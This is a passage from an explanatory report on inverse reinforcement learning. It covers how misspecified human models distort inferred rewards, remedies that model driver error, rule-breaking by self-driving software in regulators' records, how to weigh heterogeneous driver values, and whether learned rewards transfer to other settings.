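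Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a program that understood the goal would also predict finer details, such as which chapters the student reads before the exam. They find this reasonable but give a counterexample from language modelling. Linguists expected programs that represented the tree structure of sentences to predict the next word best, but simpler programs that looked only at the preceding words did better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that one remedy might be to identify the predictions most closely tied to the person's goal and concentrate on those. For the student, these might be predictions about the day of the exam.

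### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

No behavioural model is perfect, so the usefulness of IRL depends on how much small errors in the model distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that very slight errors can have very large effects. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they show that, under certain assumptions, improving the model lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward.

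#### The pessimistic result

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank all possible policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and 0.5 means the two are almost unrelated. If the program's discount factor differs at all from the person's, or if the program is slightly wrong about how actions change the world, there is no guarantee that the reward it learns will be less than 0.5 away from the person's. These results cover perfect-choice, noisy-choice and maximum-entropy models.

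Suppose a driver's discount factor is 0.9 and a program assumes 0.89. Adding 0.9x points for entering a side road and deducting x for leaving it one step later doesn't affect the driver's choices, so x can't be inferred from the log. But with the program's discount factor, the change makes entering worth 0.9x − 0.89x = 0.01x more. If x is 100, this is only 1 point, but if x is 10,000, it is 100 points and may outweigh everything else. Drivers whose goals are very different by the program's measure would therefore leave identical logs, and the program can't infer a reward that is close to all of those goals.

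Mistaken beliefs about other people have a similar effect. Suppose the driver behind eases off 80% of the time when someone pulls out. A person who gains 2 when the driver eases off and loses 3 otherwise can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. So can a person who gains 5 or loses 15 in the same two cases. If a program uses 50% instead of 80%, it calculates −0.5 for the first person and −5 for the second, although they behave identically.

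Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour, which can reverse the inferred preference. A driver who pulls out 50.5% of the time seems to like pulling out very slightly, but at 49.5% the same driver seems to dislike it. Skalse and Abate accept that this example isn't very worrying, because few people are so close to indifferent. But they prove that setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't remove the problem, because a reward can be large due to parts that don't affect choices, such as a constant added to every option.

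#### The optimistic result

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between what people really do and what the model predicts for someone with their goals. Their main result is

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

Here c measures how clearly a change in the weights shows up in behaviour. If c is large, people with different goals act differently and the program can tell them apart.

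In the example of 100 logs, suppose drivers' true weights are 2.66 for progress and 3.43 for closeness. The model then predicts that 37 will stay, 54 will take the wide gap and 9 the tight one. Some bias leads drivers to choose 30, 60 and 10 instead, a KL divergence of about 0.011. As before, the program infers weights of 3.52 and 3.57, so it overestimates the weight on progress by about a third, and the squared error is 0.76. Here c can't be larger than about 0.012, so the theorem could at best guarantee a squared error below about 1.8. The actual error is within that bound, but a rather small error in the model still has a noticeable effect on the inferred weights.

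Hong and colleagues also prove that when actions are continuous, as with steering, one can always construct a person whose behaviour is extremely close to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person is much more likely to take exactly the actions in the log, but within a range so narrow that they would hardly ever land in it. They argue that this is unlikely in practice, since the bias has to match the particular recording.

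#### Which assumptions differ?

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards considered | Every possible reward, unless the designer restricts them | A family with adjustable weights, of which only one set fits best |
| Effect of rewards on behaviour | May be zero for some changes in reward | Every change in the weights must affect behaviour |
| Measure of error | How differently two rewards rank policies | Squared distance between the weights |
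| Type of guarantee | Must hold for every reward considered | Holds on average over the logs a person might produce |

The two results are compatible because the optimistic one excludes the rewards that cause the problem in the pessimistic one. Changing x in the side-road example has no effect on behaviour, so c would be zero and the limit on the error would be infinite. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases, more than one reward fits the data. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a single best fit is strong. They made it to study errors in the behavioural model separately.

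Their other main assumption is that if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails, even though it seems natural.

For driving, the risk of a false picture depends largely on how flexible the reward is. A weighted sum of eight features, such as speed and comfort, usually can't express a large bonus for entering one particular side road, which makes the optimistic assumptions more plausible. But such a small family of rewards may not contain the driver's real objective, and the guarantee assumes that it does. A neural network can represent many more objectives, including many that fit the log equally well.

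The limit also becomes looser when people plan further ahead. If people misjudge how their actions change the world, the limit on the KL divergence is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, the value that Cornelisse and colleagues used for each tenth of a second of driving. Real errors may be much smaller than the limit, but at that value the theorem does little to guarantee that they are small.

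#### The experiments

Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result in small grid worlds where each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. They simulated people who underestimated this risk and others who were too impatient. In both cases, the inferred reward was only slightly wrong when the simulated person's behaviour was close to the model.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. A program then inferred the pad's position from how people played. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program at first assumed near-perfect play, and the researchers replaced that assumption, step by step, with a model that imitated these players. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved.

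This is encouraging, but the program had only one number to infer, and the better models contained a copy of the players' own behaviour. Nobody has an accurate model of how drivers would behave under every goal they might have.

### Remedies that model human error

A person's mistakes can help a program infer what they want if it knows what kind of mistakes they make. In the procrastination example, a rational person works on the first day whether R is 1.5 or 10. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 works on the first day if R is above 3, on the last day if it is between 2 and 3, and never if it is below 2. The program can therefore infer from Alice's delay that R is between 2 and 3. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that, more generally, a program that knows the type of irrationality can infer the reward better from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one.

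An approximate model can help too. If the program assumes that k is 0.5, it places R between 1.5 and 2. This is too low, since the true value is 2.4, but it is much closer than an estimate below 1.

Learning the mistakes from data is harder. According to Hong and colleagues, researchers tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour across several similar tasks, and concluded that this is hard without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives a reason to expect this difficulty.

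#### Estimating what drivers notice

Banerjee and colleagues developed a method that estimates what a driver tends to overlook. It assumes that people notice a limited set of objects and plan as if nothing else were there. The probability of noticing a set of objects C is

P(C) ∝ exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias)

The value is what the plan achieves in the real situation, which includes any objects the driver missed. The bias describes a person's habits. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not.

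The table gives invented values for a driver behind a lorry, with a car in the next lane and another parked at the roadside. The last column adds a bias of −6 to every set that includes the car in the next lane.

| Objects noticed | Value of plan | Value minus number of objects | Probability | Probability with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 2 | 1 | Under 1% | 67% |
| Lorry and next car | 8 | 6 | 73% | 24% |
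| Lorry, next car and parked car | 8 | 5 | 27% | 9% |

Without the bias, the driver nearly always notices the car in the next lane and usually ignores the parked car, which doesn't affect the plan. With the bias, the driver overlooks the car in the next lane two times out of three. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might then infer that the driver doesn't mind being close to other cars.

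Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a program could recover such biases from driving alone. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits on the grid, each making 125 trips. The program estimated biases about cones and ice well, but those about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so high that most drivers noticed parked cars whatever their habits, so the bias had little effect on their driving.

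They then used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset that required merging, yielding or changing lanes. From 12 minutes of driving by each of 215 simulated drivers, the program reliably recovered three attention biases concerning how other vehicles were moving relative to the driver.

The surrounding traffic in these scenes was real, but a trained program did the driving, and Banerjee and colleagues had built it to make the kind of mistake they were looking for. They assumed that each driver noticed the same objects throughout a scene, whereas a real driver may look up halfway through. Most importantly, the driver's reward was already known. Banerjee and colleagues leave testing on human driving, and estimating the reward and the biases together, to future work.

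In principle, varied logs could help to distinguish a bold driver who has seen the next car from a driver who hasn't. The bold driver should still become less willing to pull out as the car gets closer, while the other will pull out just as readily however close it is.

#### Estimating beliefs

Economists can infer people's beliefs when their goals are obvious. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server values winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0. With the goal fixed, the researchers could use the direction of each serve to estimate how players thought direction affected their chances of winning. They also had to restrict the form these beliefs could take.

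Driving seldom has such a clear goal, because people trade off time, comfort and safety. A designer could start with situations where the goal is fairly obvious, such as a driver following directions to an address, and use them to estimate what drivers believe about traffic. Those beliefs could then help explain choices where the goal is less obvious. Hong and colleagues report that earlier work inferred rewards more accurately by learning people's mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world. But if the program allows both goals and beliefs to vary freely, a detour could again mean either that the driver likes the road or that they wrongly think it is faster.

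#### Keeping several explanations

A program can keep several explanations when they all fit the data. In the example with unrecorded rain, it could keep two: a closeness weight of 6.9 with no effect of rain, and a weight of 1.9 with rain lowering the score by 1. Both give the same predictions for a dry day with light traffic and a wet day with dense traffic. Their predictions differ for a dry day with dense traffic, when drivers would pull out 50% of the time under the first explanation and 73% under the second. The program can therefore identify which observation would distinguish them, and a car can leave extra room until it has that evidence.

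Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data. A designer can make those predictions without identifying the true reward. Others depend on which reward the designer picks, so the designer has to check each prediction separately.

The candidates can include different behavioural models as well as different rewards. The program that allowed for Alice's procrastination included both a rational and a hyperbolic planner, and it worked because one of them was roughly right. It would be no better at explaining why someone walked to a closed café, because neither planner allowed for a false belief.

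## Whose driving should count, and what of driving that breaks the rules?

Even if a program inferred every driver's goals correctly, a car should not adopt some of them. People speed, roll through stop signs and follow too closely, often on purpose. More than half of the students Ziebart and colleagues questioned liked driving above the speed limit, and an accurate reward function for those drivers would include a bonus for speeding.

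A *descriptive* model of driving predicts what people will do, while a *normative* model sets out what a driver ought to do. A self-driving car needs both. At a crossroads, it should allow for the car on its left rolling through a stop sign, so its model of other drivers has to include their bad habits. But it should still stop at its own sign. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a descriptive model, and a designer who gives the inferred reward to the car uses that model as a normative one.

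The objective a driver follows can differ from the one a car should follow, partly because drivers don't bear all the harm they might cause. Suppose rolling through a stop sign saves a driver time worth 1 and imposes a risk worth 2 on the people crossing. A driver with a social value orientation of φ weights their own outcome by cos φ and other people's by sin φ, so they roll if cos φ is greater than 2 sin φ, which holds for angles below about 26.6°. A driver at 20° cares somewhat about other people and still rolls every time. A program could infer the 20° exactly, but the pedestrians never agreed to that trade-off. A car that weighed both sides equally, at 45°, would stop.

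### Rule-breaking in regulators' records

In October 2020, Tesla deliberately built a common human habit into its cars when it released a "rolling stop" function for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention at all times. At junctions where every approach has a stop sign, the function let the car go through at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. Tesla listed the conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The function worked only if the driver had switched it on, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

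A person who rolls through a stop sign might give much the same reasons. But engineers wrote these conditions, so the case isn't evidence of what a program would learn from human logs. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to disable the function. It knew of no collisions or injuries. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and a public copy of the recall data, *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022), lists its completion rate as 100%.

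Incomplete stops came up again a year later, in a recall of all 362,758 cars with the FSD software (Fortune, 2023). The software could behave unsafely around junctions and did not always follow speed limits. The regulator's examples included failing to stop completely and driving straight on from a turn-only lane.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a wider investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering about 2.88 million cars. It started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports concerned cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. By December, NHTSA had received 62 complaints, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked Tesla for logs, timelines and an account of how the system detects signals and road markings.

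The investigation was apparently still in its preliminary stage in October 2026. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* shows its opening but no upgrade or closure, and La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still lists the red-light and wrong-lane incidents among the regulator's concerns. NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis in March 2026.

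NHTSA did not attribute these violations in either document to training on human driving, and some of them don't look like ordinary human habits. Several cars ran a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and in at least some of the reported crashes the car had apparently come to a full stop before driving through the red light. A misread signal would explain that better than a copied habit, though the investigation still has to establish the cause. A violation alone doesn't show whether a car learned a bad habit, followed an engineer's setting or failed to see the sign.

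Speeding is harder to classify. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition concerns about 1,000 cars and four reported incidents, none involving a crash. La Opinión reports that NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

### When should a car follow local custom?

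Drivers predict what other cars will do from what cars usually do. At a junction where nearly everyone rolls through without stopping, a driver may assume that the car in front will keep going and look away to check for traffic. A car that stops fully could be hit from behind. On a motorway where most people drive at 120 kilometres per hour, a car that keeps to a limit of 110 gets in other drivers' way. With ten cars per kilometre travelling in its direction, about 100 would have to pass it every hour, many by changing lanes.

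But a shared habit can still be dangerous. Suppose a child steps out 13.3 metres ahead of a car outside a school. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour can just stop in time. At 40, it would still be moving at about 35 when it reached the child. The danger is the same even if every other driver on that road also does 40. Most days nobody steps out, so a log will contain hundreds of fast trips that ended well.

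Software also spreads a habit further than any driver could. By the time of the recall, tens of thousands of cars had software that included the rolling stop. A fleet that copied the average speed of traffic would help keep that average where it is. But automated cars can also slow traffic down, since a car that keeps to the limit on a single-lane road makes everyone behind it do the same.

Following custom makes most sense where the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing, such as taking turns when two lanes merge, and least sense where the danger is the same whatever others expect, such as driving fast near a school. Motorway speed falls between the two, because faster crashes are worse but large differences in speed also cause trouble. A log shows how common a habit is, but that isn't enough to determine whether the habit's benefit comes from everyone sharing it.

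### Careful drivers, hard limits or separate scores?

One remedy is to learn only from good drivers, as Motional did for DriveIRL. UC Davis' project outline *AI Learning with Diverse Data* notes that expert driving data are expensive, while lower-quality data are cheaper and more plentiful. It proposes learning from both, using a cautious form of IRL that limits errors when the reward has to extrapolate beyond the data.

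A designer could instead filter ordinary logs, but the amount of data left depends on whether the filter removes whole trips or only the violations. Suppose drivers roll through 20% of stop signs and a typical trip includes ten. Rejecting every trip with a rolling stop would keep only about 11% of trips, while removing just the rolling stops would keep 80% of the stops.

Selection can also remove useful lessons, such as how to recover when coordination fails, which may be why copying only the best games worked badly in Yang and colleagues' crossing game. Someone also has to define a good driver. Choosing drivers who have never crashed would include many who tailgate but have been lucky. If good drivers are instead those who obey the law, the standard comes from the law and the log only supplies examples of it.

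A car with hard limits discards any action that breaks a rule and uses the learned reward to choose among the rest, as DriveIRL does with its safety filter for following distance. A regulator can check a limit without understanding the reward. But a limit doesn't change the learned preference. If drivers in the log like to do 60 in a 50 zone, a car that has learned their objective will tend to drive at whatever lower cap the designer sets.

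A speed cap need not match the legal limit. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report, says Tesla has promised that its cars in Europe will not exceed the speed limit by more than 10%, which would allow 55 in a 50 zone. It also describes tests in Belgium and Denmark in which the cars had difficulty reading speed limits and road signs. A car that misreads the limit will apply the wrong cap.

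Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that it can be hard to make software follow even a clear rule. In Atlanta and Austin, its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Waymo finished updating its whole fleet in November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA later began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

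Strict limits can also leave a car with no permitted way forward. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line, a filter that forbids crossing the line will keep the car waiting until someone moves the van. Designers have to write exceptions, and every exception needs conditions, much like those for the rolling stop.

Separate scores for law and custom allow such trade-offs. Suppose the limit is 50 and traffic is doing 60. The car could choose its speed v to maximise

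score = −L(v − 50)² − C(v − 60)²

where L is the weight on the law and C is the weight on matching traffic. The best speed is (50L + 60C)/(L + C). With equal weights the car drives at 55, and even if the law has nine times the weight of custom, it drives at 51. If the penalties grew in proportion to the difference in speed instead of its square, the larger weight would win outright and the car would drive at exactly 50 or exactly 60. These choices are at least visible, whereas a single reward learned from the log would mix them into one preference for driving at about 60.

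Hard limits are best for clear rules that the car can reliably detect, with exceptions for emergencies and blocked roads. Within those limits, the car can learn trade-offs, such as comfort against progress, from careful drivers' logs. It should still learn its model of other people from everyone, including those who run red lights.

### When the average driver does not exist

Law-abiding drivers also differ, so a single reward can misrepresent them. If half the drivers in a log keep a one-second gap to the car in front and half keep a three-second gap, the average is two seconds, which none of them keeps.

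Maximum-entropy IRL can make this mistake. If the designer uses the gap and its square as features, the model has to match the log's average gap of two seconds and its standard deviation of one second. The best fit is roughly a bell curve centred on two seconds, so the model treats a two-second gap as about 65% more likely than a gap of one or three seconds, although no two-second gap occurs in the log.

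An average gap of two seconds happens to be reasonable for a car choosing its own gap, but it is a poor prediction of what other drivers will do. At 20 metres per second, the model predicts a space of 40 metres in front of the next driver, when the real space will be 20 or 60 metres. Averaging can also produce behaviour that no driver would choose. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it.

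Sorting drivers into a few groups avoids the false average and leaves more data for each fit than fitting each driver separately. A program can start with a rough guess at each group's reward, assign every driver to the group whose reward best explains their behaviour, refit the rewards and repeat. In this example it would soon settle on one group that keeps a one-second gap and another that keeps three seconds. A real driver, though, may keep a three-second gap on Sunday and a one-second gap when late for work on Monday.

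### Learning several objectives, or choosing one

*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, addresses logs that mix calm and aggressive drivers. Koev argues that standard IRL, which assumes all demonstrations share one style, usually reduces such a mixture to an arbitrary average. The thesis builds on IQ-Learn, which learns the value of each action from demonstrations and derives the reward from those values.

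Koev splits the reward into the car's own progress and a measure of how its actions affect its neighbours. The designer sets a target for how the car should treat those neighbours, which determines whether it ends up considerate or pushy. An extra term in the training objective steers the program towards that target. The program can still learn from the whole mixed log how cars move and what happens when they brake or turn, because all drivers have that in common.

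Koev tested this in a small grid world, a simulation with several vehicles and chance events, and a simulated junction, and reports that the extra term could steer the car towards the chosen social behaviour. These simulations give little idea of how well the method would work with noisy logs from real roads. Its main attraction is that the social target is an explicit setting, which a regulator could inspect. However, the log does not supply that setting, and the method is not designed to identify which groups of drivers exist.

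Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, do try to find the groups. They assume that people in a society broadly agree on what each value means but disagree on how much it matters. Two people may agree that one train route is faster and another more comfortable, and still choose differently. If Aᵢ(e) measures how well an option e serves value i, each group scores options by

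score(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The measures A are common to everyone, and each group has its own weights. The program learns both, along with who belongs to which group, from people's comparisons between pairs of options.

It has to balance two aims. *Representativeness* is the average share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Suppose five hurried people and five cautious people each compare the same four pairs of drives, and the two types disagree on two of the pairs.

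| Number of groups | Best representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | – |
| Two | 100% | 50% |
| Ten, one for each person | 100% | 0% |

A single set of weights must be wrong about half the people on each disputed pair. Using ten groups is no more accurate than using two, and several of the ten are duplicates.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on real data about choices between train routes, and examined whether the groups it found reflected travellers' stated purposes, such as shopping or business. The assumption that people share the same meaning of each value may not hold for driving. Someone who keeps a one-second gap may care about safety as much as anyone but believe that one second is safe. It would then be wrong to attribute the short gap to a low weight on safety. The method includes a check on this assumption, called *coherence*, which measures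 how often the shared meaning of a value agrees with people's own judgments about it. Those judgments come from asking people which option better serves each value, and a driving log doesn't contain such answers.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) is a later version that extends the idea from single choices to sequences of actions. It learns a policy for each group as well as a set of weights, and was tested on two artificial decision problems. It also relies on comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider it risky to learn values from behaviour alone, because the resulting reward may separate the best behaviour from everything else without ranking the alternatives. A car needs that ranking whenever the best option is unavailable, for example to choose the least bad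 gap when none is safe.

### How to weigh the groups

Once a program has found the groups, somebody still has to decide what a car shared by all of them should do. Suppose 70% of people prefer a one-second gap and 30% prefer three. A designer could choose the gap g that minimises

0.7 × |g − 1|ᵖ + 0.3 × |g − 3|ᵖ

With p = 1, the gap is the one the larger group prefers, one second. With p = 2, it is the average, 1.6 seconds. As p grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and the gap approaches two seconds. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite earlier work that forms a consensus in this general way, with results that range from maximum utility to maximum fairness. The log can provide the 70%, the 30% and the two preferred gaps, but not the value of p.

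A driving log may not show what share of people prefer each way of driving, because it gives more weight to those who drive more. A taxi driver who covers ten times the usual distance has ten times the influence. Cyclists, pedestrians and people who live beside the road appear only as objects that drivers avoid, although they bear much of the risk. Giving everyone an equal say would require evidence from people who never drive. If a one-second gap between cars is too dangerous, it should be ruled out before anyone counts preferences.

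Companies can pass part of the decision to the owner. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a speed profile called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to release notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* mentions reports soon afterwards of cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs. The regulator responded that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying the law. A robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel, so the company that sets its objective also decides, within legal limits, how much weight to give the passenger's hurry relative to everyone else's safety.

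## Does the approach carry over from roads to other parts of social life?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from roads. Economists have applied similar methods to car purchases, tennis serves and serialised fiction, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is not limited to traffic. But they collected new records and fitted a new reward for each study, which does not establish the stronger claim that a reward learned in one setting stays valid in another.

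A setting can change in three ways. The physical conditions may change while the person and activity stay the same, as when it starts to rain. The person may change, as when a program applies one person's reward to somebody else doing the same thing. Or the activity may change, as when a program that learned someone's objective from their driving tries to help them at work.

### New physical conditions

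Suppose a driver travelling at 20 metres per second starts to react 50 metres before a stationary queue. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 49 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 70 metres. A program that copied the driver's 50 metres would hit the queue at about 45 kilometres per hour. A program that had learned the driver's objective, to stop short of the queue without wasting time, could calculate a new braking point if it had the right braking rate for the wet road.

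The reward remains valid only if the driver cares about the same things to the same degree and the features keep their meaning. Huang and colleagues measured closeness as the number of seconds to the car in front. A one-second gap is more dangerous on ice than on dry tarmac, so a weight learned on dry roads would be too low on icy ones, even if the driver's fear of crashing had not changed.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose a way to handle this. Their example is a robot arm in a kitchen, which can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The person's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases. What changes is how much the distance from the stove matters for safety. They therefore learn the two parts separately:

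R(s) = w₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + w₂φ′₂(φ₂(s), s) + …

Each φ is an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, and each φ′ adjusts that feature to the rest of the situation. When the stove is off, φ′ gives every distance the same value. The weights still express the trade-offs between features, so they can stay the same when the stove heats up.

The program learns the adjustments by showing a person two situations and asking in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as keeping its distance from a laptop. The mug the robot is carrying may be full in one and empty in the other. In tests with simulated people, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as a method that learned many tasks together. Twelve real participants also taught it their own preferences. However, the method starts from features that somebody has already chosen, and it learns from answers to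 questions rather than from logs.

The Danish car-tax study made the same kind of transfer, with changed prices instead of changed road grip. According to Rawat and Rust, it found that Denmark could lower its tax on new cars, raise its tax on petrol, and leave most citizens better off while collecting more revenue from cars and cutting carbon dioxide emissions. These results are calculated and depend on buyers' tastes staying the same. If a lower tax made large cars fashionable, the estimated preferences would be out of date.

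### New people

A person's behaviour reflects both their preferences and their circumstances. Someone who never overtakes may be cautious or may drive a slow van, and a program that copied the van driver would not overtake even in a fast car. A program that infers a reward can separate the two explanations if it knows what each vehicle can do. But the inferred reward applies to another driver only if that driver makes the same trade-offs.

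*Meta-learning*, in which a program starts from an estimate based on many people and corrects it with one person's own data, requires less similarity.

Suppose drivers' closeness weights average 10, with a standard deviation of 2 (and the speed weight at 1). A short log from a new driver suggests a weight of 16, with a standard error of 4. The usual way to combine the two figures is to divide each by its variance:

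estimate = (10/2² + 16/4²) / (1/2² + 1/4²) = 11.2

Across drivers in general, this reduces the typical error from 4 to about 1.8. But if the new driver's weight is 16, the estimates will centre on 11.2 with a typical error of 4.9, which is slightly worse than using only that driver's data. With 16 times as much data from this driver, the estimates would centre on 14.8. Adding more drivers like those already in the data would not help, because it would only make the average more precise.

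The starting estimate does the most harm when it is based on people who are too alike. If the program had learned from commuters whose weights had a standard deviation of only 1, it would estimate the new driver's weight at 10.4. *Data for IRL* contrasts the values of a Silicon Valley programmer with those of an Indian farmer. A program that had learned only from programmers would misjudge the farmer's values and be slow to correct the error.

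More elaborate versions of meta-learning choose a neural network's initial settings so that a little extra training adapts it to each new task or person. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues cite evidence from reinforcement learning that simply training on many tasks and then fine-tuning works at least as well with less computation, so the more elaborate methods may not be worthwhile.

### New activities

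A driving policy can't be used in a meeting, because actions such as steering don't exist there. A reward built from speed and distance to other cars doesn't carry over either. To transfer between activities, a reward needs features that exist in both, and people have to trade them off in the same way in both. *Data for IRL* gives an example where these conditions aren't met. People express the value of safety differently in discussions of nuclear disarmament than in discussions of Covid-19 measures, and the value of freedom applies only to Covid-19 measures.

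A more abstract trait, such as patience or concern for others, might carry over. The obvious candidate is social value orientation, an angle that represents how a person weighs others' rewards against their own. But drivers' estimated angles can change so much during a single merge that they are weak evidence of how those drivers treat colleagues.

Erik, who commented on *Data for IRL* and was sceptical of IRL in general, does not see dependence on context as a crucial obstacle. That is reasonable if every context produces enough data for a program to learn a separate reward for it, but few activities produce records as usable as those from traffic.

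### Why traffic is favourable

The table compares traffic with three other parts of social life on five properties that make goals easier to infer.

| | Traffic | Office work | Friendship | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until results appear | Seconds | Hours to years | Often years | Years or decades |
| Actions on record | Most movements | Clicks and messages, few conversations | Messages and calls | Posts and donations, but not votes |
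| Predicting the alternatives | Physics and simple models of drivers | Depends on colleagues | Mostly guesswork | Experts disagree |
| Shared rules | Traffic law | Contracts and procedures | Mostly unspoken | Rules for voting, none for choosing |
| Plausible goals | Few | Several | Many | Many |

Each property removes some ambiguity. When results appear within seconds, even a short clip can contain both a decision and its outcome. Because the physics is known, a program can generate the options a driver passed up, whereas nobody can simulate the phone call that someone decided not to make. Shared rules explain much of what drivers do without reference to individual tastes. Since most drivers want to arrive soon, safely and in reasonable comfort, a program can start with a short list of features.

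Friendship has almost none of these advantages. Someone who doesn't reply to a friend for a week may be angry, busy or giving the friend some space, and the log is the same in each case. Yang and colleagues could rank outcomes in their crossing game because they had set the payoffs. Researchers can't rank the outcomes of a friendship this way because no one sets its payoffs.

Political choices are ambiguous, and there are also too few of them to identify a person's views. A person who votes every four years from the age of 18 to 74 casts 15 votes. If each is a choice between two parties, the votes can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets of views. Someone who can be for, against or neutral on each of ten issues has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets of views, so a lifetime of votes could not distinguish them all, even if the ballot were public and the voter never made a mistake. Posts and donations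 add evidence, but they come disproportionately from people who like to post or can afford to give.

Office work is the most promising of the three, because computers can record so much of it. Researchers have also recently tried to infer office workers' goals from everyday records.

### Goals inferred from computer records

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes statements about a person from their emails or screenshots. A large language model proposes each statement with a confidence from 1 to 10. From a wedding invitation, for example, the program might state with high confidence that the user is invited and with low confidence that the user needs a suit. It then looks up related earlier statements and revises them.

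They tested it first on 18 people, most of them recruited at a university. Each person supplied their last 200 emails and judged ten statements from the full program and ten from each of two simpler versions. They judged 76% of the full program's statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence, compared with 73% and 74% for the simpler versions. In a second test, five people let the program watch their screens for five days and judged 79% of its statements correct. All five were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, because the test required people to trust the researchers with their screens.

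These percentages depend on how bold the statements are. "P3 works on research related to civil and environmental engineering" is easy to get right, while "P4 is unhappy with their job", which P4 confirmed, is more impressive. Some errors came from treating everything in the inbox as evidence about its owner. For example, one person's program inferred that person's interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence.

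Shaikh and colleagues describe the confidence figures as well calibrated, but the evidence is mixed. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. On emails, the program scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. On screenshots, it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much.

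Some of the same researchers then tried to predict what people would do next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, about 1,800 hours in total. A language model turned the screenshots into 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. The researchers' program, LongNAP, uses the last 16 actions and its notes on the person's past to predict the next eight, or roughly two minutes of phone use. Another language model scores the prediction from 0 to 1 by how similar it is to what the person did.

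When the researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person, it scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, a commercial language model given examples from the person's history. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions reached 0.5, the level at which the main actions roughly match. Its scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46 across people. The commercial model already scored 0.42 and 0.41 on the two most predictable people.

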